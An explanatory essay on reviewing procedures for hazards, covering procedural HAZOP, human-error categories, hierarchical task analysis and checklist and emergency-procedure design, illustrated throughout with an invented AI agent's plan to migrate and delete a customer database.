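# Procedural HAZOP and Human-Error Taxonomies for Reviewing Sequences of Actions

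## What it means to review a procedure for hazards

A procedure is a written sequence of steps for a task, such as starting a boiler, preparing a drug for a patient or restoring a computer system after a failure. Reviewing a procedure for hazards means working out, usually before anyone carries it out, how each step could go wrong, what would follow, and what (if anything) would stop the harm. Chemical engineers and specialists in human error have developed several methods for this since the 1960s. They include procedural HAZOP, which adapts the hazard and operability study used on chemical plants; SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach; and STPA, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts start from the losses they want to avoid and work back to the actions that could cause them. The methods share most of their basic ideas but sometimes use different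 terms for them.

### Equipment and actions

Most hazard studies examine equipment. In the usual form, which *HAZOP* (Rausand, 2005) describes, a team of engineers divides a plant into sections on its drawings, picks one place at a time (a pump, a vessel, a length of pipe) and considers how conditions there could differ from the design. For example, the team considers what would happen if a pipe had no flow, and what could cause this, such as a blockage, a burst, or a valve that somebody closed by mistake.

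A pipe has a flow and is always there, whereas a step in a procedure is an action that someone has to carry out at a particular point in a sequence. That person can skip the step. They can also do it too early or too late, and an otherwise correct action can do damage at the wrong moment.

Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that in the 1980s teams tended to study batch processes, in which a plant makes one load at a time through a series of operations, as if they were continuous. They should have treated each step as a separate action with its own prompts. Crawley thinks they probably missed many possible outcomes. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement rather than a count, but it is plausible, because a team that considers only flows and pressures has nothing to prompt it to ask what happens if the operator adds the second ingredient first.

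Rausand instructs reviewers to break a procedure into steps, define the intention of each step and the conditions around it, and otherwise proceed much as they would for a plant. The review still covers equipment, since a step can fail because the operator forgot it or because the pump did not start.

### The basic terms

A *step* is one action on one object, and reviewers apply their prompts to each step. "Close valve 12" is one step, but "Make the tank safe" is several, and a reviewer who treated it as one would have trouble saying what it means to do half of it.

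The *intention* of a step is the result it should bring about, which the wording may not state. For example, the intention of closing valve 12 might be to keep solvent out of a tank while someone works inside. If the valve closes but leaks, the operator has followed the instruction, but the step has not achieved its intention. The team therefore writes down the intention before looking for hazards.

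A *deviation* is a way in which a step can depart from what its author intended. Reviewers look for deviations by applying *guide words*, which are standard prompts such as "skip" or "out of sequence". They try each relevant guide word on every step, including steps that nobody is worried about. There is no official list of guide words, and Rausand gives three sets for procedures alone.

The *consequence* is what would result from the deviation. It may be an injury or a fire, but Rausand also counts operating problems such as a shutdown or a poor product. The two need separate entries in the record, because a deviation's size is a poor guide to how serious its consequence will be. The psychologist James Reason notes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the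 same kind of slip at the controls of a nuclear reactor can contribute to a disaster. In their 1980 draft handbook on human reliability for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann call errors that happen to do no damage "no-cost errors" and advise plant managers to act on them promptly. Their example is a cup of coffee that lands on the floor but could have landed on the control panel.

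A *safeguard* is anything that prevents a deviation from causing harm, or limits the harm. Rausand distinguishes safeguards by how they work. An alarm detects a deviation. An automatic controller compensates for one, for instance by cutting the feed to an overfilling vessel. A blanket of inert gas over a flammable liquid prevents a deviation, an emergency trip stops one from escalating, and a relief valve lets the pressure out. The review team records each deviation in a worksheet, along with its possible causes, its safeguards, any further action the team recommends, and the name of the person who must take that action.

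The distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission appears throughout the literature. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to do all or part of a required action. In an *error of commission*, the person does an action wrongly or does a wrong action. Swain and Guttmann also count as commission any action done out of sequence or at the wrong time, and any extraneous action, meaning one that is not part of the procedure. They list these separately because the causes often differ. How an error is classified can depend on when someone observes it. A nurse who gives a dose an hour late has made an error of timing, and so of commission, but for most of that hour an observer would have called it an omission.

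### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The terms omission and commission describe errors by what an observer would see, while James Reason classifies unsafe acts by what the person intended. His four categories, slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, appear in nearly every later method.

A *slip* is an action that does not go as planned, typically because of inattention, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5. A *lapse* is also a failure to carry out a sound intention, but it is caused by a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets a dose until well after it was due. The review of medical definitions in *What do family physicians consider an error?* notes that slips are generally observable and lapses are more internal. A *mistake* is an action that goes as intended but follows an inadequate plan. Reason's examples are a physician who uses the wrong formula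 to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease, and a junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they don't know the disease requires one.

A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a safety procedure or rule, usually without any wish to cause harm. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, Reason describes railway workers whose rule book forbade them to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. The workers stood there anyway because some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact.

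A single accident can involve several of these. According to Reason, the planners of the 1986 Chernobyl test made mistakes, an operator made a slip that took the reactor below the required power, and the operators then deliberately departed from safe procedure to finish the test.

A category in one way of sorting errors can include errors from several categories in the other. Reason divides the control of an action into four stages (forming the plan, storing the intention, executing it, and checking progress) and notes that an omission can begin at any of them. The person may never see the need for the action, may forget it, may leave it out while busy with the rest, or may fail to notice afterwards that it is missing. Because omissions can arise in so many ways, Reason expects them to be the most common type of error, and says that they are.

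Errors can be hard to classify even after the event. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, warns that the same error may result from a slip or from a mistake. Experts also define the categories differently. Swain and Guttmann use "intentional error" for an operator who departs from the written procedure in the belief that another way is better, which would include much of what Reason calls violation. They exclude sabotage because their handbook covers only people who mean to do the right thing. Uncertainty about causes matters little at first to a reviewer working in advance, because the guide word "Skip" leads the team to consider a missed step whether someone might forget it or decide against it. The cause starts to matter when the team chooses a safeguard, since a reminder helps an operator who might forget the step but not one who has decided to skip it.

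### Two lines of descent

Methods for reviewing procedures come from two groups of people who had different problems.

The first group worked at ICI, the British chemical company, where new plants were quickly getting larger and performing badly. Crawley mentions a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that the company abandoned within six months of start-up. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months to study the design of a new phenol plant, looking for possible deviations and their consequences. Rausand dates the method's beginnings to 1963 and Crawley to 1964. Crawley dates the first trial of the fully developed method, on a boiler plant, to 1968. ICI kept the method in-house for some years. Courses for outsiders began in 1974, shortly after the Flixborough chemical works disaster,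 and SCI reports that the first one filled up.

Reviewing a procedure seems to fit HAZOP's origins, even though HAZOP began as a study of large continuous plants in their steady state. The ICI teams had adapted Method Study, a factory-management technique for questioning how people do a job and whether each part of it is necessary. The 2015 edition of a standard guide to HAZOP applied the method to a written procedure and showed that the procedure itself was dangerous. Crawley, a co-author of the guide, remarks that this analysis returned in some respects to the method's roots.

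The other line starts with aircraft. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated crash landings of the B-17 bomber in 1942. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, and pilots under pressure were mistakenly retracting the gear instead of the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other, and these errors virtually disappeared. Researchers in ergonomics, the study of how to fit work and machines to people, learned from such cases that many "pilot errors" were design errors.

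Swain wanted numbers. In 1962 he presented a technique for predicting rates of human error, known as THERP, and Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, published his monograph *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963) the following year. The setting was at first nuclear weapons and not nuclear power: Boring (2012), in *Fifty years of THERP and human reliability analysis*, writes that Swain's group spent the 1960s gathering performance data mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly. Swain and Guttmann later did the human-error analysis for WASH-1400, a major American study of reactor safety, and their 1980 handbook grew out of that work. Its basic quantity is the human error probability,

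human error probability = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error.

The definition is simple, but the data were scarce, and Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that they extrapolated most of their figures from related tasks or relied on their own judgement. Read and colleagues cite later specialists who concluded that analysts should focus more on identifying possible errors than on quantifying them. On that view, human-reliability analysis ends up close to HAZOP, listing what could go wrong at each step and what to do about it. The two traditions had also begun to borrow from each other. For example, one of Rausand's sets of guide words for procedures is adapted from Barry Kirwan, a specialist in identifying human error.

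Read and colleagues grant that work on human error has been useful, but argue that ergonomics must now move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems. Swain and Guttmann had already gone some way in that direction. They define an error as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, attach no blame to it, and hold that most errors in a well-structured workplace are caused mainly by the equipment, the written procedures and the management.

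### An agent's plan to move a database

An AI agent is a program that uses tools to carry out tasks. It can run commands, edit files and operate other software. An *agent plan* is a sequence of steps that an agent proposes to take. If the agent writes the plan out before acting, someone can read it and approve, change or refuse it. This review is useful because some steps are irreversible, and an agent may finish the plan faster than a person can follow. Changing a line of text beforehand takes almost no effort.

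The invented plan below serves as the example throughout. A company wants to move its customer database to a new system, and its agent proposes to:

1. announce a maintenance window
2. stop writes
3. take a backup
4. test that the backup restores
5. copy the data
6. compare old and new
7. switch the application over
8. delete the old database

"Writes" are changes to the data, and stopping them keeps the old database from changing during the copying. The application is the software that staff and customers use, and step 7 points it at the new database. Steps 3, 4 and 6 are safeguards and don't move any customer records. A safeguard in a procedure is often just another step, so somebody can skip it.

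If the agent omits step 4, it makes the backup and goes straight on to copying. Nothing looks different, and no harm follows unless the backup is corrupt. In that case the company will probably find out when it needs the backup, perhaps after step 8 has removed the original. The comparison in step 6 can still reveal a bad copy while the old database exists, but it doesn't test the backup.

In an error of commission at step 8, the agent deletes the new database instead of the old one, performing the right action on the wrong object. The application loses its data at once. The old database still has most of the records, but not any changes customers have made since step 7. The backup doesn't contain them either, because the agent took it before the switch. A safeguard against losing those changes has to work before the deletion, for example by having a person confirm the database's name, or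 keep a copy of the new database as well.

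## Breaking a task into steps: hierarchical task analysis

Reviewers apply guide words to steps, so someone must first break the task into steps. The usual method is hierarchical task analysis (HTA), which describes a task as goals, subgoals and rules for when to carry out each one. The psychologists John Annett and K. D. Duncan set it out in 1967, and it was first used to train operators for steel and petrochemical plants. Automation had made such jobs less physical and more mental, and the older time-and-motion studies could not describe work that was largely watching instruments and deciding what to do. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, lists interface design, error prediction and the division of work between people and machines among HTA's later uses.

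### Goals, operations and plans

An HTA begins with goals. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, explains that people may reach the same goal in different ways at different times, so a list of actions can mislead a reader who doesn't know their purpose. A goal is best stated as a condition that someone can check, such as "the tank is empty".

The basic unit is the *operation*, which consists of a goal, an input (the circumstances that call for action), an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. For someone hammering a nail, the input is a nail that sticks out, the action is a blow of the hammer, and the feedback is the sight of the nail flush with the wood. Annett thinks people often underestimate problems with feedback, perhaps because instructions tend to take the form "do x" and leave out the state that x should produce. Slow feedback makes these problems worse,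 as when an operator cools a vessel and learns only from a later laboratory test how the product has changed.

Analysts split each operation into smaller ones, which should not overlap and should together cover everything the larger one requires. They number the overall goal 0 and its parts 1, 2, 3 and so on. The parts of operation 2 are then 2.1, 2.2 and so on. These numbers are labels and need not match the order of work. A separate rule, called a *plan* in HTA, sets that order. (An agent plan, by contrast, is the sequence of steps itself.) *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* (Huddlestone and Stanton, 2016) defines an HTA plan as also covering what triggers each sub-operation and what ends it.

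Annett gives four symbols for plans. "1 > 2" means first 1, then 2, and "1 / 2" means one or the other. "1 + 2" means both at the same time, and "1 : 2" means both, in any order. A warship's anti-submarine team, for example, has to keep scanning for new threats while it classifies the ones it has found, so its plan is 1 + 2.

Describing repetition takes words as well as symbols. Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout in which the cashier selects an item, works out how to price it and enters the price, then repeats these steps if there are more items and otherwise finds the total. The cashier refers difficult problems to a supervisor, and that operation carries a warning that supervisors are not always at their desks.

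The type of plan gives the analyst a first idea of what might go wrong. People forget parts of long sequences that they seldom practise. When they have to choose, they may apply the wrong rule, or the right rule to the wrong object. Doing two things at once can distract or overload them.

### The database plan as a tree

The agent planned the customer database move as a flat list of eight steps. The table below groups them under subgoals and gives each subgoal a plan. The four steps marked "added" were not in the agent's list.

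The overall goal, numbered 0, is to have the application running on the new database with every customer record intact. Plan 0 is 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 > 5, but if subgoal 2 or 3 fails, the agent does subgoal 6 and stops.

| Subgoal | Steps | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No changes to the old database | 1.1 announce a maintenance window<br>1.2 stop writes | 1.1, then 1.2 when the window opens |
| 2. A backup that works | 2.1 take a backup<br>2.2 test that it restores | 2.1 > 2.2. If the test fails, repeat from 2.1. After two failures, give up |
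| 3. An accurate copy in the new system | 3.1 copy the data<br>3.2 compare old and new | 3.1 > 3.2. If they differ, repeat from 3.1. After two failures, give up |
| 4. Customers using the new database | 4.1 switch the application over<br>4.2 allow writes (added) | 4.1 > 4.2 |
| 5. The old database retired | 5.1 check for faults in the new database (added)<br>5.2 delete the old database | 5.1 a week after the switch. If there are no faults and a person approves, 5.2. Otherwise keep the old database |
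| 6. The move called off | 6.1 allow writes to the old database (added)<br>6.2 tell staff and customers (added) | 6.1 > 6.2 |

In the flat list, "stop writes" comes directly after "announce a maintenance window". An agent that followed the list literally could send the announcement at noon and lock customers out a second later. Plan 1 adds the missing condition that the window must open before writes stop.

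Steps 2.2 and 3.2 are checks, and a check is useful only if its result can change what happens next. An agent following the flat list tests the backup and then copies the data, even if the test failed. Human readers can easily overlook this because nobody would knowingly continue with a broken backup, and they assume the missing condition without noticing.

Plans 2 and 3 also contain loops, and the limit of two attempts is easy to leave out. HPOG's fact sheet *What is Task Analysis?* has an example in which workers try to clear a blockage and repeat the steps if it remains, with no limit on the number of attempts. People would eventually give up and call someone, but a program might keep trying long after the maintenance window had closed. On the second attempt in plan 3, the new database already contains a faulty copy, so the agent may need to empty it first to avoid duplicating records.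 That step is another opportunity to delete the wrong database.

Some of the added steps came from looking for actions that belong in pairs. Adams, Rogers and Fisk, in *Guidelines for Training Functional Task Analysis*, give the example of "open lid", which should prompt an analyst to look for "close lid". The agent's list has a step that stops writes but none that allows them again. If the agent stopped writes by locking the old database, switching to the new one also restores them. If it stopped them in the application, they stay blocked for customers until somebody notices. The list also has no steps for cancelling the move, so after a failed copy the old database would remain locked even though nothing was wrong with it.

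A numbered list also makes every ordering look equally important. Taking the backup before copying is cautious, but if copying only reads the old database, the agent could do these steps in either order (2 : 3) without harm. But deleting the old database before comparing it with the new one could permanently lose records.

### When to stop splitting

An analyst could go on splitting operations indefinitely. Annett and Duncan's stopping rule is to stop when

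probability of failure (p) × cost of failure (c)

is acceptably low. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 50 chance of getting the announcement wrong, which would cost £500 in complaints, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the wrong database, which would cost £2 million. The products are £10 and £2,000. A company that accepts up to £100 per operation would leave the announcement alone and split the deletion further, although the deletion is 20 times less likely to go wrong.

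The deletion might be split into three steps: look up the name of the old database, check that nothing is still connected to it, and enter the command. A reviewer can then consider what would happen if the agent looked the name up in an out-of-date file. A reviewer who saw only "the old database retired" might not realise that the agent would do something irreversible.

The level of detail matters because SHERPA and similar methods apply their error modes to the bottom level of the tree, so an action that the analyst has not separated out gets no review of its own. For example, if "compare old and new" is left as a single step, the review may miss that the comparison only counts the records and would pass a copy in which every date has its day and month swapped.

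This exposes a weakness in the stopping rule. Analysts estimate p and c before they split an operation, but they may discover how it can fail only by splitting it. Annett accepts that p and c are often estimates, and adds that the right depth depends on who will do the task, since a training programme for novices needs far more detail than a study of how experienced operators would cope with new equipment. A reviewer may not know whether an agent is more like a novice or an experienced operator, because it could be expert at database commands but not know how this company names its databases.

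Dividing a task into finer steps does not capture things that the notation leaves out. In *Enhanced Task Modelling for Systematic Identification and Explicit Representation of Human Errors*, Fahssi, Martinie de Almeida and Palanque (2015) point out that HTA has no way to describe the knowledge a task requires, so it does not help find errors that come from missing or false knowledge. For instance, an HTA tree would not normally show that the agent has to know which database is live. They also write that HTA can describe only sequences, which seems wrong given Annett's symbols for parallel and unordered operations, but their point about knowledge still holds.

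### Would two analysts draw the same tree?

HTA is probably not very reliable, although the evidence is thin. Stanton and Young, in *What price ergonomics?*, trained eight people in each of several methods and tested the methods on a radio-cassette player. HTA had a reliability of 0.226, the lowest of any method tested, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The keystroke-level model, which predicts how long a task will take, scored 0.916. Stanton and Young do not specify whether the figure compares different analysts or the same analysts on two occasions, and the study was also small. Stanton (2016), in *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods*, reviewed the books on such methods published over the following fifteen years or so and found very little change in how they reported reliability.

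Some of the variation comes from the order in which analysts work. Adams and colleagues report that analysts who completed the top level first tended to produce narrow, deep trees, while those who followed one branch to the bottom before starting the next tended to produce broad, flat ones. Reviewers need not worry about a difference in shape if the bottom steps are the same.

Missing plans are a more serious problem, because the plans contain the conditions and loops. Huddlestone and Stanton describe a group of training officers new to HTA in which only one tried to record any plans. Professionals leave them out too. In a survey of some 90 task analyses from the defence and nuclear industries, half of the military reports included an HTA, but only a minority had plans. Most of the nuclear reports had plans, and those without them seemed to concern simple sequences. Adams and colleagues found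 that novices also rarely stated how to tell whether a goal had been met.

Annett recommends consulting several sources and showing the draft to people who know the job. Seeing it sometimes makes them realise that something that has never happened could happen. This takes time, and Annett reports that when nine engineering students tried eleven common methods, HTA took them the longest.

Language models could take over some of this work. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that helps specialists estimate human error probabilities. Four language-model agents break down a case, one each for the task, its context, the mental activities involved and the time limits. A language model then proposes the categories needed to look up an error probability, and an expert accepts or corrects them. The task agent describes objectives, typical errors and complexity, but it doesn't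 produce a tree with plans, so a reviewer could not rely on it to show what should follow a failed check. Xiao and colleagues also used language models to help prepare their test cases, which makes the test weaker than one with independently written cases.

Wingren, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction*, worked in the opposite direction, using a human-made analysis to design a machine's behaviour. They filmed two pharmacists serving people who played customers, analysed the task with HTA, and turned the goals in the analysis into states of a robot's program. The analysis helped them identify when a pharmacist should take over from the robot. They suggest that the approach could extend to language models.

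### Task networks and agents' lists

The *hierarchical task network*, used in automated planning, is a close relative of HTA. Programmers give the planner a library of methods, each describing how to break a larger task into smaller ones and when the method applies. The planner keeps replacing larger tasks with smaller ones until only actions the machine can perform directly remain. Wingren and colleagues note that an HTA can be a basis for such a network.

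However, an HTA analyst stops breaking down a task when the remaining risk is acceptable, while the planner stops when it reaches executable actions, even if one of them is dangerous. An HTA can also include branches for failure, such as subgoal 6 above, whereas a basic planner returns one sequence that should work from the current situation.

The computer scientist de Silva compares these planners with belief-desire-intention agents, an older type of agent program that also expands subgoals according to context. Basic versions of these agents choose how to pursue a subgoal when they reach it, and researchers have worked on giving them the planners' ability to look ahead. If an agent looks ahead, a reviewer can read the full sequence of actions before anything happens. If it doesn't, the reviewer can still inspect its library of methods, because the agent can only combine methods that somebody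 has written.

An agent based on a language model usually has no such library. It writes a new task list for each job, often a short flat one like the eight steps of the database plan, and may revise it while working. Adams and colleagues found that human novices also mostly write lists when nobody tells them what format to use. A reviewer can build the tree from a flat list but has to ask about any condition the agent left out, since a guess might not match what the agent will do.

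### When the later steps are unknown

HTA assumes that analysts can find out what a task involves by watching people do it, reading the manuals or interviewing experts. For a new system, Annett suggests studying a similar existing one and asking the designers "what if" questions. An agent's task may be harder to specify in advance. If step 3.2 shows that 400 of two million records differ, the next step depends on what is wrong with those 400, so the agent cannot write that step until it has examined them.

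A plan can include foreseen alternatives, but many of them make the tree hard to use. Wingren and colleagues found HTA poorly suited to interactions among several actors in which later actions depend on earlier ones. They write that HTA plans allow for some of this dependence but soon become cumbersome and cluttered.

Starting from goals helps somewhat, because subgoal 3 is an accurate copy no matter how the agent repairs the 400 records. The agent must still not delete the old database until it has that copy. Annett describes design studies in which analysts deliberately stop at goals because nobody has chosen the equipment yet. A reviewer could likewise approve the repair as a goal, without steps.

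But the reviewer cannot find errors in steps that nobody has written. For example, the agent might repair the copy with a command that runs in the wrong direction and overwrites good records in the old database. To prevent this, the company could review the repair separately once the agent has proposed it, or give the agent read-only access to the old database until step 5.2.

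## Writing procedures that can be reviewed

A task analysis lists the steps and the conditions between them. A writer still has to word them so that the operator and the reviewer understand them the same way. Aviation and nuclear power have detailed rules for this, many of them written after accidents.

### Checklists on the flight deck

In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after leaving Detroit because its crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. The crew should have caught this with the taxi checklist, which Northwest pilots usually ran within a minute or two of starting to move. But this crew was busy with new weather and runway information, and by the time they had dealt with it, the aircraft had passed the places that normally reminded pilots to start the list. A warning system that should have detected the omission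 also failed.

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, told the investigators that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. Degani and Wiener (1990) set out to do that research in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline without telling the crews what the study was about, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports.

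Airline pilots use checklists in two main ways. In "read and do", one pilot reads out an item and the other carries it out. In "do, then verify", the pilots set up the aircraft from memory and then use the list to confirm the important items. Most airlines have preferred the second method or a mixture, because it gives the crew two chances to get each listed item right. With "read and do", a crew that loses its place can miss an item, and no later check will reveal it.

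The second chance helps little if nobody looks at the controls. Pilots often answered as soon as they heard the item, and two of the six crews that Degani watched on Boeing 757s skipped the in-flight checklists for a whole leg. In 1988 a Delta jet crashed on take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth, also without flaps. The first officer had given the correct reply to "flaps", including the settings and the indicator light, less than a second after hearing the word. Degani and Wiener sensibly recommend that pilots reply with the actual reading, because it is easy to say "checked" or "set" without looking, but the Delta first officer had already replied that way.

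Interruptions are dangerous because a paper checklist doesn't show how far the crew has got, so the pilots have to remember. One crew noticed before leaving Denver that the aircraft had not yet been fuelled for the trip, carried on with the rest of the list, and discovered about ten minutes after take-off that the fuel had never arrived. Some airlines told pilots to announce "hold" and the name of the item whenever they had to stop, but pilots said they rarely did this. Another airline made crews restart the list, which is practical only if the list is short.

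Interruptions are also the reason for putting critical items first. A captain usually calls for a checklist at a quiet moment, and the chance of a distraction grows as the crew works through it. On the Delta flight, the flaps came in the last part of the taxi list, after a delayed engine start. The crew thought they were fourth in the queue, but they were cleared onto the runway within 15 seconds of beginning to start the engine, and they hurried through the remaining items. Degani and Wiener accept that putting critical items first can conflict with following the layout of the cockpit or the order of events outside, but think it should usually take priority. They also recommend that crews recheck one or two critical settings before take-off, since a change of runway can make the first setting wrong.

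The database plan follows the rule even though it leaves the deletion until last, because the most important items on a checklist are those that do harm if someone omits them. Forgetting to delete the old database only wastes some storage. The backup test and the comparison are critical in this sense, and both come before the switch. The week-long wait before the deletion is a more serious problem than the order of the steps. An agent may have lost track of the job by then, so the plan needs a written record of which steps are complete.

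### Emergency procedures in nuclear plants

Nuclear operators rely on written procedures in emergencies, when they may not know what has gone wrong. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* asked plants to apply good human-factors practice and to cover the milder, more likely emergencies that earlier procedures had neglected. The NRC's *Inspection Manual* lists NUREG-0899, the agency's main guidance on writing such procedures, as a reference.

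Northern States Power Company's *Emergency Operating Procedures Generation Package* (1983) contains the rules for procedure writers at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota. The left column of each page lists actions and their expected results, and the right column lists what to do if those results don't occur. On the sample page, the operator checks that all the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, are fully in. If two or more are not, the operator turns to the right column and adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, for each rod still out.

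When everything goes well, the operator can read straight down the left column. A reviewer can look down the right column for gaps where nobody has written what to do after a failed check. Such gaps are much harder to notice in ordinary prose.

Most of the other rules concern wording:

- Each step deals with one idea and names the exact object. An operator who has done half of a double instruction may tick it off as complete.
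- A caution comes immediately before the step it concerns, so that the operator reads it before acting. Writers may not use a caution in place of an instruction, which an operator looking for the next action could pass over.
- "WHEN" introduces a condition that the operator should expect, and "IF" introduces one that is possible but unexpected. Writers may not mix "AND" and "OR" in the same action, because "if A and B or C" has two meanings.
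- Limits are numbers with a range, such as 62 (60 to 64)%, which saves the operator from doing arithmetic.
- Operators do numbered steps in order but may do bulleted ones in any order, the same distinction that HTA makes with ">" and ":".

A *hold point* is a place in a procedure where work stops until a condition is true or a named person agrees. The word "WHEN" can mark a hold point if the operator knows to wait. The agent's original plan had no hold points, not even one to wait for the maintenance window to open.

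Northern States Power also warned its writers against too much detail. It told them to include what a newly trained and licensed operator would want in an emergency, but let them leave out the expected results of routine tasks. Operating crews reviewed the drafts and tried them on a simulator.

### Current guidance for industrial sites

British and American guidance for chemical plants is similar. HSE's *Revitalising procedures* recommends one action per step, warnings that explain what could happen, and, where possible, steps written out in full instead of references to other documents. HSE describes a major incident after which investigators found critical information scattered over several documents with incorrect cross-references. HSE's *Operating Procedures* adds that prerequisites belong at the start, so the operator can check that it is safe to begin, and that someone should walk through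 the procedure at the plant before the company issues it.

*Key Principles for Operating Procedures*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) and its Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), was updated in October 2024. It recommends assigning each emergency shutdown step to a specific qualified operator, so that two people don't each assume the other has done it. Temporary procedures should have an expiry date or condition, and a site that disables a safeguard needs a process for restoring it. The database plan had a fault of this kind because it lacked a step to allow writes again.

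HSE wants a procedure to explain why its key steps are necessary, whereas AIChE wants background kept out of emergency shutdown steps and put in a supplement if anyone needs it. Both positions make sense, because an operator has little time to read in an emergency, but on an ordinary day may skip a tedious step if they don't understand its purpose. Someone reviewing an agent plan before it runs is usually closer to the operator on an ordinary day.

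### Does the format reduce errors?

There is less evidence for these rules than their wide use might suggest. Degani and Wiener found almost no research on the checklists then in use. Sixteen years later, Burian (2006), in *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation*, still found relatively little guidance for designing emergency checklists. Designers generally relied on the aircraft's technical requirements, precedent and their own judgement.

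The most relevant experiments compared paper with computer displays. According to Degani and Wiener, Rouse and Rouse tested a display in 1980 that dimmed each completed item, and found that people made fewer errors and finished sooner than with paper. In 1982, Rouse, Rouse and Hammer used a flight simulator to test a computer checklist that also received information about the state of the aircraft. The error rate was again significantly lower than with paper, but paper was significantly faster. The researchers thought that training or a better keyboard would probably remove the delay. These results support tracking the user's place in a checklist, but the experiments didn't separate the effect of tracking from other differences between screens and paper.

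Boeing later built an electronic checklist into the 777. Boorman (2001) explains that the main aim was to prevent the errors crews make with paper checklists, but the designers also had to avoid introducing new ones. Earlier displays carried this risk. On one of them, a pilot who switched to another list before finishing the first would erase the record of skipped items.

Swain and Guttmann put numbers on the benefit of ticking items off. Degani and Wiener quote their estimates for nuclear plants: 1 error in 100 items for a checklist with nowhere to mark completed items, and 3 in 1,000 for one with a place to do so. If each item has the same error probability p and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n items is

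1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

On some older airliners, the checklist before engine start had 76 items. For a list that long, the formula gives a 53% chance of at least one error without tick boxes and 20% with them. For ten items, the figures are about 10% and 3%. The inputs are expert estimates, so these results are rough. Swain and Guttmann also thought people may be more likely to overlook any given item on a longer list. If so, the formula understates the advantage of a short list.

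None of these studies tested the two-column format or the placement of cautions. The case for both rests on accidents, operators' experience and fairly obvious reasoning. That is probably enough to justify using them, but not to predict how many errors they would prevent, especially for an AI agent.

### Six fields for one step of an agent plan

Degani and Wiener's *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (1994) lists what a procedure should specify: the task, when to do it, who does it, how, in what sequence, and what feedback shows that it worked. Combined with the nuclear and chemical rules, this list gives a six-field form for a step in an agent plan.

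The *action* is a single verb, and the *exact object* is what the agent will act on, named so that it cannot refer to anything else. The *precondition* is what must be true before the agent starts, including any approval. The *expected result* is something the agent or another program can read from the system, such as a count of records, rather than "Copy successful", which would be the equivalent of a pilot's "checked". The fifth field is *what to do if the result is not obtained*, which comes from the right-hand column of the nuclear format.

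The sixth, *how to undo it*, has no column of its own in the nuclear format, perhaps because operators in an emergency are trying to reach a stable state rather than return to the earlier one. An agent often works on systems where a mistake can be undone and undoing it is the best response, so a reviewer needs to know which steps can be undone.

In the original plan, step 8 was "delete the old database". Here it is in the new form, with invented names for the databases and servers:

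| Field | Step 8 (5.2 in the task analysis) |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete |
| Exact object | The database `customers-2019` on server A. The live database is `customers-2026` on server B. |
| Precondition | At least seven days have passed since the switch, and step 5.1 found no faults. Nothing has connected to `customers-2019` in that time. Today's backup of `customers-2026` has passed a restore test. The database manager has seen the exact object above and approved its deletion. If any of these is false, keep the database and tell the manager. |
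| Expected result | Server A no longer lists `customers-2019`. The application can still open and save a test customer's record. |
| If not obtained | If the command fails or gives no reply, do not send it again. List the databases on server A and report to the manager. If the application cannot open or save the record, make no further changes and call the manager. |
| How to undo it | No command reverses the deletion. Restore the backup from step 3, which the company keeps for 90 days. It contains no changes made after the switch. |

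Filling in the form exposes two weaknesses in the plan. The precondition mentions a backup of the new database, but no step makes one. A precondition, like a caution in a nuclear procedure, can't replace an instruction, so the agent has to add steps to take the backup and test it. If the agent then deletes the wrong database, the company loses only the changes made since that backup.

The last field also suggests a safer order, in which the agent would take the old database offline for a week before deleting it. If a forgotten monthly report depended on the old data and ran that week, it would fail while someone could still bring the database back within minutes.

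The fifth field can't cover every failure. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic systems, and when the captain asked for the procedure, the flight engineer said there was none. The crew improvised a crash landing that well over half of the passengers survived. Degani and Wiener use the case to argue that managers should not try to write a procedure for everything. When an agent with access to customer records gets an unforeseen result, its default should usually be to stop and ask, although stopping halfway can do harm if customers are locked out.

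### The cost of more detail

The original step 8 had four words, and the new version has well over a hundred. If the agent wrote all twelve steps of the expanded plan this way, the reviewer would have to read 72 entries, most of them dull. Long airline checklists had a similar problem. One airline's DC-9 pilots had 81 items to check between engine start and take-off, several times a day, and they told Degani and Wiener that they worried about poor checklist discipline on short flights. For the same stages, one airline's Boeing 757 list had 50 items and another's had 13, partly because the airline with the shorter list relied on the aircraft's computers to report some settings.

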